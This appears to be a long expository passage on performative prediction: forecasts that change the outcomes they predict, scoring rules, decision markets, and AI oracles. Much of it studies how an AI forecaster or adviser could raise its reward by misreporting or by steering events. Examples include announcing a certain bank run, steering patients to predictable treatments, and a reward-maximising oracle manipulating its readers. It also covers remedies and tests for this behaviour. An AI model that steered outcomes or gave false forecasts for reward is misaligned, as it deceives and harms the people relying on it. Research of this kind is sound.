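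A lender might care more about keeping its losses below some limit while it changes its policy than about finding the best possible model. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for this. The lender starts with a threshold so strict that nobody gets a loan and relaxes it in steps. Before each step, it estimates its expected loss from the latest data, then adds a margin for sampling error and another for how borrowers may react to the new threshold. It relaxes the threshold only as far as this total stays within the limit. With high probability, the real loss then never exceeds the limit. But the lender has to choose the margin for borrowers' reactions in advance, and the guarantee fails if that margin is too small.

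### Loans the bank never made

The theorem on retraining assumes that the bank sees the outcome for every applicant, including those it rejected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining without the rejected applicants' outcomes can go badly wrong even when people don't respond to the model.

In their example, 90% of applicants are of one type and 10% are of another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight, which can favour the smaller group over the larger one but not the reverse. With complete records, the best weight is zero, which treats everyone alike. But if the bank starts with any weight above zero, it lends only to the smaller group. All of its borrowers repay, and retraining on their records raises the weight to its maximum. The larger group never gets a loan, so the bank cannot discover the mistake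 from its own data.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data. The bank states a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and the training loss allows for the worst case in that range. Repeated retraining then keeps the model within a certain distance of the stable model that complete records would have produced. That distance shrinks as the ranges narrow or the bank accepts more people. In simulated lending, the method worked almost as well as having complete records. Its value depends on how much the bank knows about the people it rejects, and the guarantee is weak if the bank can't narrow the range from 0% to 100%.

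### Stability when the response jumps

In the Covid example, where any forecast above 50% leads to social distancing that prevents the outbreak, retraining has no fixed point. A forecaster who retrains on the latest season alone will alternate between 0% and 100%. If she instead starts at 100% and then forecasts the share of all past seasons that had an outbreak, her next forecasts are 0%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 57%. They approach 50%, and outbreaks happen in about half of the seasons. Over a long record, no fixed forecast would have scored much better on the same outcomes.

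Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that this works very generally. A learning method has *no regret* if, over time, its average loss becomes no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a forecaster runs any such method for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random for each new case, the mixture is close to *performatively stable*, meaning that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that the mixture brings about. The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond. They may respond abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold, as school counsellors and doctors often do, and they may change their own records as well as their outcomes.

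This result depends on randomising. Without it, a stable model may not exist, as in the Covid example, and even when one does, there may be no known efficient way to find it. But randomising also means that two loan applicants with identical records could get different scores because the bank drew a different model for each. The definition of stability doesn't include this drawback.

The method can also require a great many models. A social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of models needed to about

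d × log(1/e)

where d is the number of parameters and e is how far from perfect stability the mixture may be. Leaving out constants, a model with ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01 would need about 46 releases. The general guarantee for no-regret methods, whose error falls with the square root of the number of rounds, would need about 10,000. They also proved that no method can do much better when the tolerance is small. If people respond weakly and smoothly enough to meet the condition in the older theorem on retraining, the bank can average the parameters of the models in this mixture and use the result as a single stable model, which removes the need for chance.

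### Passing every gradual test

Stability compares a forecast with its rivals, but users also want to know whether they can take the numbers at face value. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can achieve this too when forecasts affect only outcomes and not the facts they are based on. He starts from a collection of tests. Each test c gives a weight to every combination of a person's features x and forecast p, and the forecasts are *performatively multicalibrated* to within e if

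|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ e for every test c

where y is the outcome after the forecast has had its effect. A test that gives everyone a weight of 1 checks only the overall average. A test that gives a weight of 1 to women and 0 to men checks the average among women, and others can concentrate on forecasts near 30%.

The forecasts come from an algorithm that Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. Before each forecast, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast, y − p), giving more weight to errors for people who resemble the new person and for past forecasts close to the one it is considering. If the sum is positive even for a forecast of 100%, the past forecasts were too low and the algorithm chooses 100%. If the sum is negative even for 0%, it chooses 0%. Otherwise the sum is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, and the algorithm searches for a forecast in between that makes the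 sum zero.

The pencil argument applies here too, with the forecaster's record of past errors as the curve. She can make that curve continuous by letting the weights change gradually, so the argument works even if people's response jumps. She chooses the forecast at which her past errors balance, so the next outcome can't push them further in a direction where they have already built up. The average error on every test then falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. The proof holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also covers people who merely react to forecasts. With 100 tests and a million cases, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.02.

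Forecasts that pass suitable tests are also stable. Let h be a rival that gives each person the forecast h(x). Then

E[(y − h)²] − E[(y − p)²] = E[(p − h)²] + 2E[(p − h)(y − p)]

If the tests include p − ½ and h − ½, multiplying either one by y − p gives an average of about zero, and so does multiplying their difference, p − h, by y − p. The last term therefore disappears. What remains can't be negative, so the rival does no better than p on the data that p brought about.

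The algorithm isn't guaranteed to pass tests that change suddenly with the forecast. In the Covid example, an outbreak follows every forecast of exactly 50% and never follows a slightly higher one. Tests that change gradually with the forecast won't detect this in the long run, but anyone who acts only above 50% will be wrong every time, like the umbrella carrier whose forecaster switched between 49.99% and 50.01%.

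### A calibrated forecast with almost the worst score

Perdomo also built an example in which a forecaster passes all the gradual tests and gives people no useful information. The outcome follows the forecast almost exactly, but is always one point closer to 50% or just past it:

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher

Every single forecast is off by one point, but the forecaster can make the average forecast match the average outcome by publishing 50% or 50.1% at random, each half the time. The event then happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1% after the higher one, so both averages are 50.05%. As the two forecasts move closer together, no gradual test can separate them, and their errors cancel.

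Compare this with publishing the same number every time:

| Published forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The forecaster who hovers around 50% has a squared error of about 0.25, nearly the highest any forecast can produce here. She is stable because the event happens half the time in her data, which makes 50% the best fixed forecast. If she had forecast 0% or 100%, her squared error would have been 0.01. Either forecast would fail a calibration test by one percentage point, but each of her two forecasts is already off by at least that much.

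The example is extreme because almost nothing except the forecast affects the event. An election also depends on the candidates and the economy, and most borrowers repay or default for reasons unrelated to their credit scores. When forecasts affect outcomes only weakly and gradually, the limit on the distance between stable and optimal models rules out a gap this large. The example proves that a well-calibrated forecast can score very poorly, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

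The score also doesn't reflect what happens to the people affected, as the cancer example showed. If the event is a recession, a forecast of 0% nearly prevents it and a forecast of 100% nearly guarantees it. Both have a squared error of 0.01, so a forecaster paid by the Brier score would have no reason to prefer the forecast of 0%.

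## A bank-run forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule

The recession forecaster could score just as well without causing harm. Under other response functions, causing harm earns the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast generally makes a run more likely. Once the newspaper has published p, the chance of a run is

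f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts comes true. Now suppose the newspaper scores the forecaster (an AI or a person) by the Brier score. The expected penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how uncertain the outcome remains. These are the results for five forecasts:

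| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who had to be accurate would have no reason to prefer the calm forecast of 10% to the panic forecast of 90%. If she can report anything, she does best by announcing that a run is certain. That report is slightly inaccurate and does a great deal of harm, because it makes a run 94.6% likely, but she is penalized only in the 5.4% of cases where no run happens.

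Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help. A forecast of 100% would risk an infinite penalty, so the forecaster scores best by reporting about 97%, and the chance of a run is then about 94%.

### Trading accuracy for certainty

The problem doesn't depend on having several fixed points. Take an event for which

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3) = 0.21 + 0.3p

Only a forecast of 30% comes true, and its expected penalty is 0.21. To find the best report, write the expected penalty as f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which simplifies to p² + f(p)(1 − 2p). Then

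p² + (0.21 + 0.3p)(1 − 2p) = 0.21 − 0.12p + 0.4p²

The slope of this curve is −0.12 + 0.8p, which is zero at p = 0.15, so the best report is 15%. The true chance is then 25.5%, and the expected penalty is 0.201. The 10.5-point error adds 0.011 to the penalty, but the lower report makes the event less likely and so easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by 0.020.

The same steps work for any smooth response function. If f′(p) is the slope of f at p, the best report between 0% and 100% satisfies

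f(p) − p = f′(p) × (½ − p)

In the example, the error is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. The equation also shows that honesty is rarely optimal. At a fixed point the left side is zero, so a fixed point can be the best report only if it is exactly 50% or f is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a version of this for all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules and any number of outcomes. If f is drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't favour particular values or slopes, then with probability 1 no fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability is optimal.

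They also proved that, for every strictly proper rule and every such fixed point, some response function has that point as its only fixed point but lets a different report score better. For example, if f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the only fixed point is 60%, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. A report of 100% leads to a 96% chance and an expected penalty of 0.04.

### How large the errors can get

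The equation also limits the damage. If the slope of f is never steeper than L in either direction, the best report under the Brier score satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L/2

With L = 0.3, the forecast can be off by at most 15 points. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L, or just under seven points. If L is less than 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report can be no further from it than the score's limit divided by 1 − L.

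Oesterheld and colleagues checked the limits in simulations with linear response functions. With two outcomes, the worst errors matched the limit up to a slope of one half, where a forecast can be off by 25 percentage points. Above that slope, the best report under the Brier score is always 0% or 100%, and the errors shrink because almost any forecast moves the actual probability close to the forecast.

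They also generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. The average error was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. Errors tended to be larger where the forecast had more influence and where the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances. Real response functions may look nothing like these random ones, so the averages show only that large errors don't require a contrived example.

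### A scoring rule that almost works

Perhaps a better scoring rule could remove the errors. Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a convex function G(p), which is the expected score for reporting p when p is the true probability. (Here higher scores are better.) Repeating the derivation with G gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

The error is therefore small if the slope of G is small compared with its curvature. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so the best report is never off by more than L/K. In the example with the 15% report, setting K = 30 cuts the error from 10.5 points to one. The best report becomes 31.4%, and the true chance is then 30.4%.

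But the stakes vary absurdly with the true probability. With K = 30, overstating it by a given amount costs 148 times as much at two-thirds as at one half, and about 26 billion times as much at 90% as at 10%. No employer could pay a person on that scale, and an AI trained on it might learn to forecast well only at high probabilities, where errors are penalized most. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. For a given L, the gap between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between 25% and 75%.

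The rule still favours some fixed points over others. In the bank example, a large K would lead to a forecast close to 90%, because this G rewards high probabilities. If the newspaper used the mirror image, e^(−Kp), the forecast would be close to 10%. The forecast would then be nearly accurate and the bank probably safe, but only because the newspaper had built a preference for low forecasts into the pay.

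Even this repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any L above zero, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and for small L that error is at least proportional to L. With only two outcomes, a misreport and its effect both lie on the same line between 0% and 100%, but a third outcome lets a forecaster misstate the relative chances of two outcomes to make the other more likely. No proper scoring rule can make every such misreport unprofitable.

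### Paying for honesty or accuracy alone

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit. The forecaster pays a cost c if an auditor catches her misreporting, which is more likely the further her report is from the probability p the event would have had without her influence. One of Chan's models of influence includes the straight-line example above. If the chance of getting caught equals the square of the misreport, the best report under the Brier score is

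0.3 − 0.12/(2c + 0.8)

This is 15% with no audit, 25.7% when c is 1 and 29.4% when c is 10. It never reaches 30%, because for small misreports the gain from steering is proportional to the misreport, while the expected cost of the audit is proportional to the square of the misreport. Chan therefore suggests replacing the scoring rule with a fixed fee, so that the forecaster can affect her pay only through the audit and does best by reporting honestly.

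Chan acknowledges that this assumes the auditor can tell how far a report is from the truth, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A fixed fee also gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about the event.

A further difficulty arises in Chan's other model, where extreme forecasts pull the probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a safe candidate stay at home. If the candidate would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning, the audited forecaster reports 90%, and the chance falls to 64%. The audit makes her report honestly what she believed beforehand, but her forecast is 26 points too high.

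Boeken and colleagues propose paying for accuracy alone. The incentive to steer comes from the second term of the Brier penalty, so they subtract an estimate of it. Suppose n similar banks all receive the forecast p, and a share s of them suffer runs. The penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average, this equals (p − f(p))². The average penalty is then zero for forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, and about 0.003 for a forecast of 100%, so the forecaster no longer gains by announcing that a run is certain. But the method needs at least two independent outcomes for each forecast, and bank runs are rare and tend to spread from one bank to another. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the calm fixed point (10%) to the panic (90%).

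### Holding the outcome fixed

The newspaper can also remove the incentive by keeping the scoring rule and requiring the forecast to be performatively stable. It compares the published forecast p with alternatives while holding the chance of a run at f(p), so the forecaster can't gain by influencing that chance. Under any strictly proper rule, a forecast passes this test exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning f(p) = p.

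A prediction market can have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when every trader is small, and so gains little by moving the price to influence the event, the price settles close to a fixed point.

All three of the bank's fixed points pass the test, so the test doesn't determine which one the newspaper reaches. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the chance of a run that the last forecast produced, a first forecast of 59% gradually falls to 10%, and one of 61% gradually rises to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this procedure is probably safer than having a forecaster who selects the outcome, because the forecasts are honest and nothing pushes them towards a particular fixed point because it scores better. But the likelihood of a run then depends on an arbitrary first forecast.

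*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical design that would choose among fixed points deliberately. An AI predictor can answer questions about what would happen if the system published a given forecast. Separate code uses those answers to look for fixed points and chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as safety. For the bank, it could choose 10%. If there is no fixed point, it can choose a forecast that comes as close as possible to being one. This works only if the predictor estimates f well, so Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the predictor's training data.

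### Forecasts that nobody reads

An older proposal is to have the AI forecast a world that its answer can't affect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume the worst, that it is extremely intelligent and would manipulate its readers if this raised its reward. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. If I is 1 when there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, then

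reward = I × score

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody has read its answer, so it can't gain by influencing readers. With a proper scoring rule, its best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the reward is unaffected by anything that happens in the world where people read the answer.

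The drawback is that the answers people do read can be wrong. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% when the newspaper publishes no forecast. The oracle reports 20%, but the chance falls to 15.8% once readers see the report. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same problem with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 units therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and a published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to be accurate. As the network learned, its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

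A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it may be the right one for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If a heart patient's doctor would treat only in response to a forecast, the counterfactual oracle would report the untreated risk of 40%, which is what the doctor needs to know. But for the cancer patients with fast-growing tumours, it would report the same 60% that led the hospital to withhold radiotherapy, so people can still misuse an honest forecast when the forecaster has no incentive to steer them.

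The oracle learns only from erasures, so making them rarer wastes fewer answers but slows its training. Someone must also be able to observe the outcome after an erasure. If the question is whether a treatment works, a doctor has to give the treatment without having seen the answer. The newspaper also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses for planning.

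Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a short list of answers that its users think are safe. This guards against elaborate manipulation, but the design is poorly suited to forecasting bank runs because even a one-word answer could start one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

A *conditional forecast*, a prediction of what would happen if someone took a specified action, can also avoid the problem. In the Covid example, no single forecast could be right, but "0% with social distancing, 100% without it" is correct whatever policymakers decide. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. The Covid example meets this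 condition, but the bank example might not. If a forecaster stated the chance of a run with and without a government guarantee of deposits, depositors would read both numbers and might panic whatever the government did. Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false one.

### Which training methods reward steering

Oesterheld and colleagues' main theorems assume a forecaster who knows f and picks the report with the best expected score. An AI could learn to give the same reports by trial and error in training, even if no one told it that it could affect events. Whether this happens depends on the training method as well as the scoring rule.

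Suppose a model currently forecasts a 55% chance of a bank run, and the newspaper publishes each forecast during training. Ordinary supervised learning moves the forecast towards the outcome as if the forecast had not affected it, which is another form of the held-fixed comparison. The chance of a run after a forecast of 55% is 53.8%, so on average the forecast moves down. If training continues, it settles near 10%.

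*Policy-gradient* reinforcement learning tries different forecasts and makes those with higher rewards more likely. The expected Brier penalty is 0.250 for a forecast of 50%, 0.249 for 55% and 0.240 for 60%. The forecast therefore rises on average and, if training continues, ends near 100%. Both methods use the same score and the same starting point, but one leads to a calm bank and the other to a run. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each possible forecast, can also find the forecast that earns the highest reward by influencing the outcome. A search over training settings can do the same if it keeps whichever version of a model scored highest over a long period.

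None of this applies if the outcome has already happened. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains language-model agents by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers are known, mainly with the negative Brier score as the reward. The agents' forecasts can't change those answers, so the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules holds. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the same reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model.

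*FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to the newspaper's situation. It trains agents to forecast real events that are still undecided, and rewards them once the outcomes are known. If people acted on the forecasts in the meantime, the agents could in principle affect their own rewards. However, *FutureWorld* uses a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, which samples several forecasts for each question and compares their rewards. These forecasts are all scored against the same outcome, so if one of them changed the event, it would change it for the whole group, and the comparison would cancel most of the benefit. That protection would disappear if each forecast went to a different person and had its own outcome. For example, a medical chatbot rewarded for correctly forecasting each user's recovery could get higher rewards by giving answers that made recovery, or continued illness, more certain.

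Bengio and colleagues would prevent the incentive by forbidding any training signal that rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of publishing its answers. Developers therefore could not save several versions of a model and keep the one that made the smallest errors after release. That version might have been the most accurate, or its forecasts might have made events easier to predict. Developers could use what happened after release as data for a later model, but not to choose between versions of the current one.

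### Evidence from toy environments

The best experimental evidence comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The paper describes simple tests in which a learner could improve its results by predicting well or by changing what it had to predict.

In one test, the learner repeatedly forecast two random numbers, each zero on average, so the honest forecast was zero for both. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero in the next round. The learner could therefore accept a larger error in one round to make the next round easier to forecast. Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost never learned this strategy. Those trained by *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often did. They learned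 it more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

A second test used reinforcement learners whose settings gave no weight to future rewards. They could take a small reward now or give it up for a larger one in the next round. Q-learning should have taken the immediate reward, but in three of five runs it chose the other action 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last action, so the action that improved the next round tended to coincide with good rewards, which raised that action's estimated value. A developer therefore can't rule out steering just by giving future rewards no weight.

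Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service that predicted which articles users would click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner needs some skill before it can exploit its influence.

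A remedy called context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't benefit from the changes it makes. It greatly reduced steering in the two simple tests but didn't work in the news simulation.

The researchers designed these environments to make steering possible and, in the first two, easy to learn. The experiments show that changing the training method can lead a forecaster to act on an incentive that was already in the score, but not how often this happens in large language models or real markets.

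A safe training method may not prevent steering either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that even if gradient training didn't directly reward steering, a model could learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the related worry that an AI that maximises its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable.

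*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this behaviour. Researchers tell a model they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling the model they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when it expects them to follow its answer, it may be choosing forecasts that are easy to fulfil.

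## An adviser who forecasts the result of each option

A patient choosing between two treatments asks an adviser how likely each one is to succeed, and will take whichever gets the higher forecast. Conditional forecasts like these would have kept the patients with fast-growing tumours on radiotherapy. But she can take only one treatment, so nobody will ever check the other forecast against an outcome.

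Suppose the adviser believes that A succeeds 60% of the time and B 10%, and that the patient pays according to the Brier score. Compare an honest report with a false one:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Patient takes | Chance of success | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

The lie about A doesn't lower the adviser's score, because nobody takes A. The forecast for B is true, and it scores well because B's failure is easy to predict. Over 1,000 such patients, the false report leads to 100 successes instead of 600. The adviser would still pass a calibration check, since 10% of the patients who took B recovered, as forecast. The same lie also improves the adviser's logarithmic score.

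### Why another scoring rule doesn't help

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem affects every *symmetric* scoring rule. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so a 90% forecast of success earns as much when it comes true as a 90% forecast of failure. As Rubi Hudson restates the theorem in *Joint Scoring Rules*, when a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can guarantee both that the decision maker takes the best option and that the forecaster is honest about it.

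With only two outcomes, the reason is simple. Let G(p) again be the expected score for an honest forecast of p. G curves upwards under any strictly proper rule, and symmetry makes G(p) equal to G(1 − p), so G is lowest at 50%. An adviser choosing between a 50% treatment and a 10% treatment will always prefer the patient to take the second.

Dropping symmetry can solve this problem, but it can't make the adviser honest about every option. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. If two advisers' beliefs differ only about an option that nobody will take, any given report earns them the same expected score, so the score gives them no reason to report different beliefs.

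Markets have this problem too. In the *decision markets* that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker takes the one that looks best, and the organiser cancels all trades on the others. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's real chance is one third. If she corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she earns 2/9 of a point on average for her correction. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes the use of such markets for real decisions as a hard problem in general.

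### Taking the worse option now and then

One escape is to choose partly at random. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if each option has some chance of selection. The decision maker must also divide each score by the chance of the option she ended up taking. If P(a) is the chance of taking option a, then

expected penalty = Σₐ P(a) × [penalty(a)/P(a)] = Σₐ penalty(a)

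The chances cancel, so the adviser can't gain by changing them. Suppose the patient takes the higher-rated treatment 95% of the time and the other 5%. An honest adviser expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever treatment the patient favours. Claiming that A has a 5% chance raises the expected penalty to 0.63.

The division matters. Without it, the lie would still pay, with an expected penalty of 0.11 against 0.23 for honesty.

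The lottery reduces the patient's chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. She could make B much rarer, say one time in 1,000, and lose almost nothing. But if B then succeeded after a 10% forecast, the penalty would be 0.81 × 1,000 = 810. An AI trained on these scores would need a lot of data, because one rare case could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

She also has to act on the result of the draw. Before she sees the forecasts, the lottery is in her interest, since it gives her a 57.5% chance of success with an honest adviser instead of 10% with a dishonest one. Once she has read that B works 10% of the time, she would do better to ignore a draw that picks B. Chen and colleagues concede that the threat to take a bad option may not be credible, and if the adviser expects her to back out, the incentive to be honest disappears.

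A doctor would find the draw hard to defend because it sometimes gives a patient a treatment that her own adviser rates as much worse. For some choices, the worse option is fatal. Ordinary randomised trials are easier to justify because the doctors running them don't yet know which treatment is better.

Developers could avoid imposing the lottery on anyone by scoring an AI adviser on existing randomised trials, since its forecasts can't have influenced those patients' treatments. But many serious choices, such as whether to emigrate or sell a business, have no such trials.

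### Paying the adviser for recoveries

The patient could instead give the adviser a stake in her recovery. Let y be 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the forecast for the treatment she takes. One suitable reward is

y − (p − y)²

This reward has the same form as the one for training chatbots to state their confidence, so the average reward for an honest forecast is again the square of the true chance of success, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. The adviser therefore wants the patient to take A and has a reason to say 60%. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the reward favours success over failure.

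Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that every reward that works this way amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision maker's result. In the example, a share pays 1 if the treatment succeeds, and the price rises steadily as the adviser buys more, reaching 0.6 at 1.2 shares. An adviser who thinks A has a 60% chance of success stops buying at that price, having paid a total of 0.36 for shares worth 0.72 on average. The size of the purchase reveals the forecast, and owning shares gives the adviser a reason to recommend the better treatment.

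Such a reward reveals much less when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that it can give the adviser a strict reason to be honest only about the recommended option and its expected utility. Suppose a patient values full recovery at 1, disability at 0.5 and death at 0, and consider these two forecasts for an operation:

| | Recovery | Disability | Death | Expected utility |
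|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.5 |
| False report | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.5 |

Both reports earn the adviser the same amount on average, so the payment doesn't discourage the false one. A patient might well want to know that she has a 45% chance of dying. But paying for accuracy about each outcome could again favour predictable treatments over good ones.

Boeken and colleagues found an exception for a decision maker who knows that the expected utilities of any two options differ by more than some amount Δ. She can add a bonus of at most Δ, calculated with a proper score. The bonus is too small to make a worse option attractive, but it still rewards an accurate forecast for the best one. She must know Δ before she gets any advice, which is plausible for a drastic operation that will either help a lot or do great harm.

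Somebody also has to decide what each outcome is worth. Suppose A has side effects. One patient would give up at most 20 percentage points of her chance of success to avoid them, and another would give up at most 60. The first should take A, but the second should take B. An adviser paid only for recoveries would recommend A to both. The second patient could overrule the adviser if she had honest forecasts for both treatments, but this payment gives the adviser no strict reason to be honest about the treatment it doesn't recommend.

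This is harder with an AI system because its developer must choose a measure of utility for a huge number of users. Hudson points out that the outcome may change what a person values or her ability to report it honestly. For instance, an AI rewarded for patients' later satisfaction might favour a sedative that leaves them content but confused.

The share scheme has further limits when there are several advisers. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, no adviser can be allowed to profit when the project fails, so an adviser who expects failure can't bet on it. The decision maker also can't pay advisers in proportion to how much they change her mind, the way a prediction market does. An adviser whose information turns out to be useless can still expect to earn something.

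### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a payment that doesn't require anyone to specify utilities. The patient asks two forecasters about both treatments and pays each one the difference between their scores on the treatment she takes. With the Brier score, if q is the true chance of success, the first forecaster's expected reward is

[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

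The q(1 − q) terms, which made B attractive to a single adviser, cancel out. Each forecaster now gains only by being closer to the truth than the other, so neither has a reason to care which treatment is easier to predict.

The patient also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. Hudson's main theorem uses an *optimistic* rule, under which she considers only the more favourable forecast for each treatment and takes the treatment with the highest one. If both forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium she takes the best treatment and both are honest about it. (An equilibrium is a set of reports from which neither forecaster can gain by changing only their own.) For the two treatments, the proof goes as follows:

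1. Each forecaster can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other. The two scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium both expect exactly zero.
2. Suppose a forecaster puts either treatment above 60%, higher than the true chance of both. The patient will then take a treatment that somebody has overstated. The other forecaster can tell the truth about it without changing her choice and earn more than zero, so this can't be an equilibrium.
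3. Suppose a forecaster puts A below 60%. The other can report 60%, which makes the patient take A, and again earn more than zero.
4. Both forecasters must therefore report 60% for A, and the patient takes it.

If both forecasters said 5% for A, for example, either of them could switch to 60% and gain 0.55², or about 0.30.

The theorem guarantees less about the forecast for B. One forecaster could say 0% or 50% and the other could not gain by exposing the error. To expose it, the other would have to get the patient to take B by forecasting more than 60% for it, which would be at least 50 points too high and so a larger error than the first. Under the logarithmic score, however, a forecast of 0% would be too risky. The patient can rely on the number for A and on A being better, but not on the exact number for B.

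If she is willing to choose at random among the treatments she finds acceptable, she can get honest forecasts for those too. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scheme, this never requires her to risk a treatment she would refuse if she knew the truth.

Hudson also proved that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can do this. Ordinary competition between AI companies is therefore unlikely to be enough, because two chatbots could both build up excellent records by steering patients towards predictable treatments.

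The options have to be specific, too. If "A" covers several doses, the forecasters can use their forecasts to influence which dose the patient takes. Listing every variation could produce thousands of options, but the patient can split the list in half, ask about the two halves, keep the better one and repeat. For 1,000 options this takes about ten comparisons, and Hudson proved that the forecasters still have an incentive to be honest.

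### Testing competition in a simulation

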